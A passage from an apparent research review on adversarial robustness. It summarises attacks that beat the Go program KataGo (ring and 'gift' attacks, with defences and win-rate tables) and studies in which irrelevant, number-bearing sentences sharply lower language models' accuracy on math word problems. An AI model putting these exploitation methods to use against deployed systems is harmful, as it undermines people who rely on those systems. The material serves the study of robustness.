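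The attacker is generally a weak player and loses to human amateurs. It also beat other superhuman programs without further training, though less often. Human experts can copy its method.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added ring positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn. For the third, they built a professional-level program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. In the table, more search steps mean stronger play, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

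| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Newer attacks added to training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
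| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. More search often helps the defender. The new ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when the defender used 65,536 search steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The newly trained attack on the nine-round defender fell to a 4% win rate at 4,096 search steps.

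Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, and after every round the defender soon won more than 95% of games against the previous attacker. But an attacker could beat it again by using a slightly different ring or different stones inside it, although humans find all these variants about equally easy to handle. No later published defence appears to have solved the problem.

The feature-based account fits part of this if any legal move by the attacker counts as an allowed change. A rule for judging a group's safety from local patterns would predict the winner in ordinary games, but the attacker can steer the game into positions where the rule is wrong. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned such a rule. The vision transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause, though another architecture might learn a similar rule.

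But ignoring a fragile pattern would not fix the problem, because according to Tseng and colleagues, the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. No small area of the board shows whether a chain of stones closes into a ring, so a network has to combine evidence from the whole chain. This resembles the constructed tasks in which robustness requires a new non-linear feature, except that here even training on examples that need the feature did not teach the programs a general version of it.

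The likely cause also differs. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never explore certain positions. The weakness would then come from positions missing from the training data rather than from patterns in the data. The Go case therefore contradicts the broad claim that every exploitable weakness comes from a fragile but predictive pattern, but not the narrower claim about small perturbations of images.

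### Irrelevant sentences in mathematical problems

A math word problem has a single correct answer, so the original notion of usefulness applies more easily. The perturbation is an irrelevant sentence added to the problem, which readers can see and should ignore. Researchers usually write these sentences in advance instead of searching for the worst one, so the studies measure distraction rather than worst-case robustness.

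According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause lowered language models' accuracy by up to 65%. They took this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Later studies also found large effects. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta's share of correct reasoning steps on five-step problems fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Errors grew faster on longer problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added sentences containing one number each to school problems in Bangla. Two such sentences reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

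Irrelevant sentences seem to do the most harm when they contain numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that such sentences reduced performance by up to 51.55%. A few irrelevant sentences without numbers did little harm, but performance eventually collapsed as more were added.

The feature-based account may explain why adding irrelevant numbers does more harm than adding other text. Suppose that 90% of the problems in a collection require every number in the text. An answer calculated from all the numbers is then right about 90% of the time, which makes it a useful feature. This feature is highly non-linear in the words. It is also non-robust, because adding one irrelevant number to each problem makes the answer almost always wrong. However, none of these measurements shows that the models learned to calculate answers this way.

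Another result from *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* points to reliance on predictive cues. When the researchers deleted the question from each problem, OpenAI's o3 still gave the expected answer 35% of the time, compared with 97% for complete problems. The paper suggests that models partly rely on memory, but they may also guess the missing question from the rest of the text.

However, a misleading cue can't be the whole explanation. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant text changed the amount of text that reasoning models wrote for the same problem. It also found that Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned the extra text only briefly, to note that it was irrelevant, and showed no sign of misunderstanding the task. The extra text therefore affected the computation even though the reasoning apparently treated it as irrelevant.

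There is little evidence on whether larger models resist distraction better. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested the Llama-2 family on problems with distracting numbers. On complex problems, only the smallest model (7 billion parameters) got clearly worse as the distraction increased. On simple problems, larger models were not consistently more robust, which the paper attributes partly to how well each model followed the required answer format. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so these results may not hold for current models.
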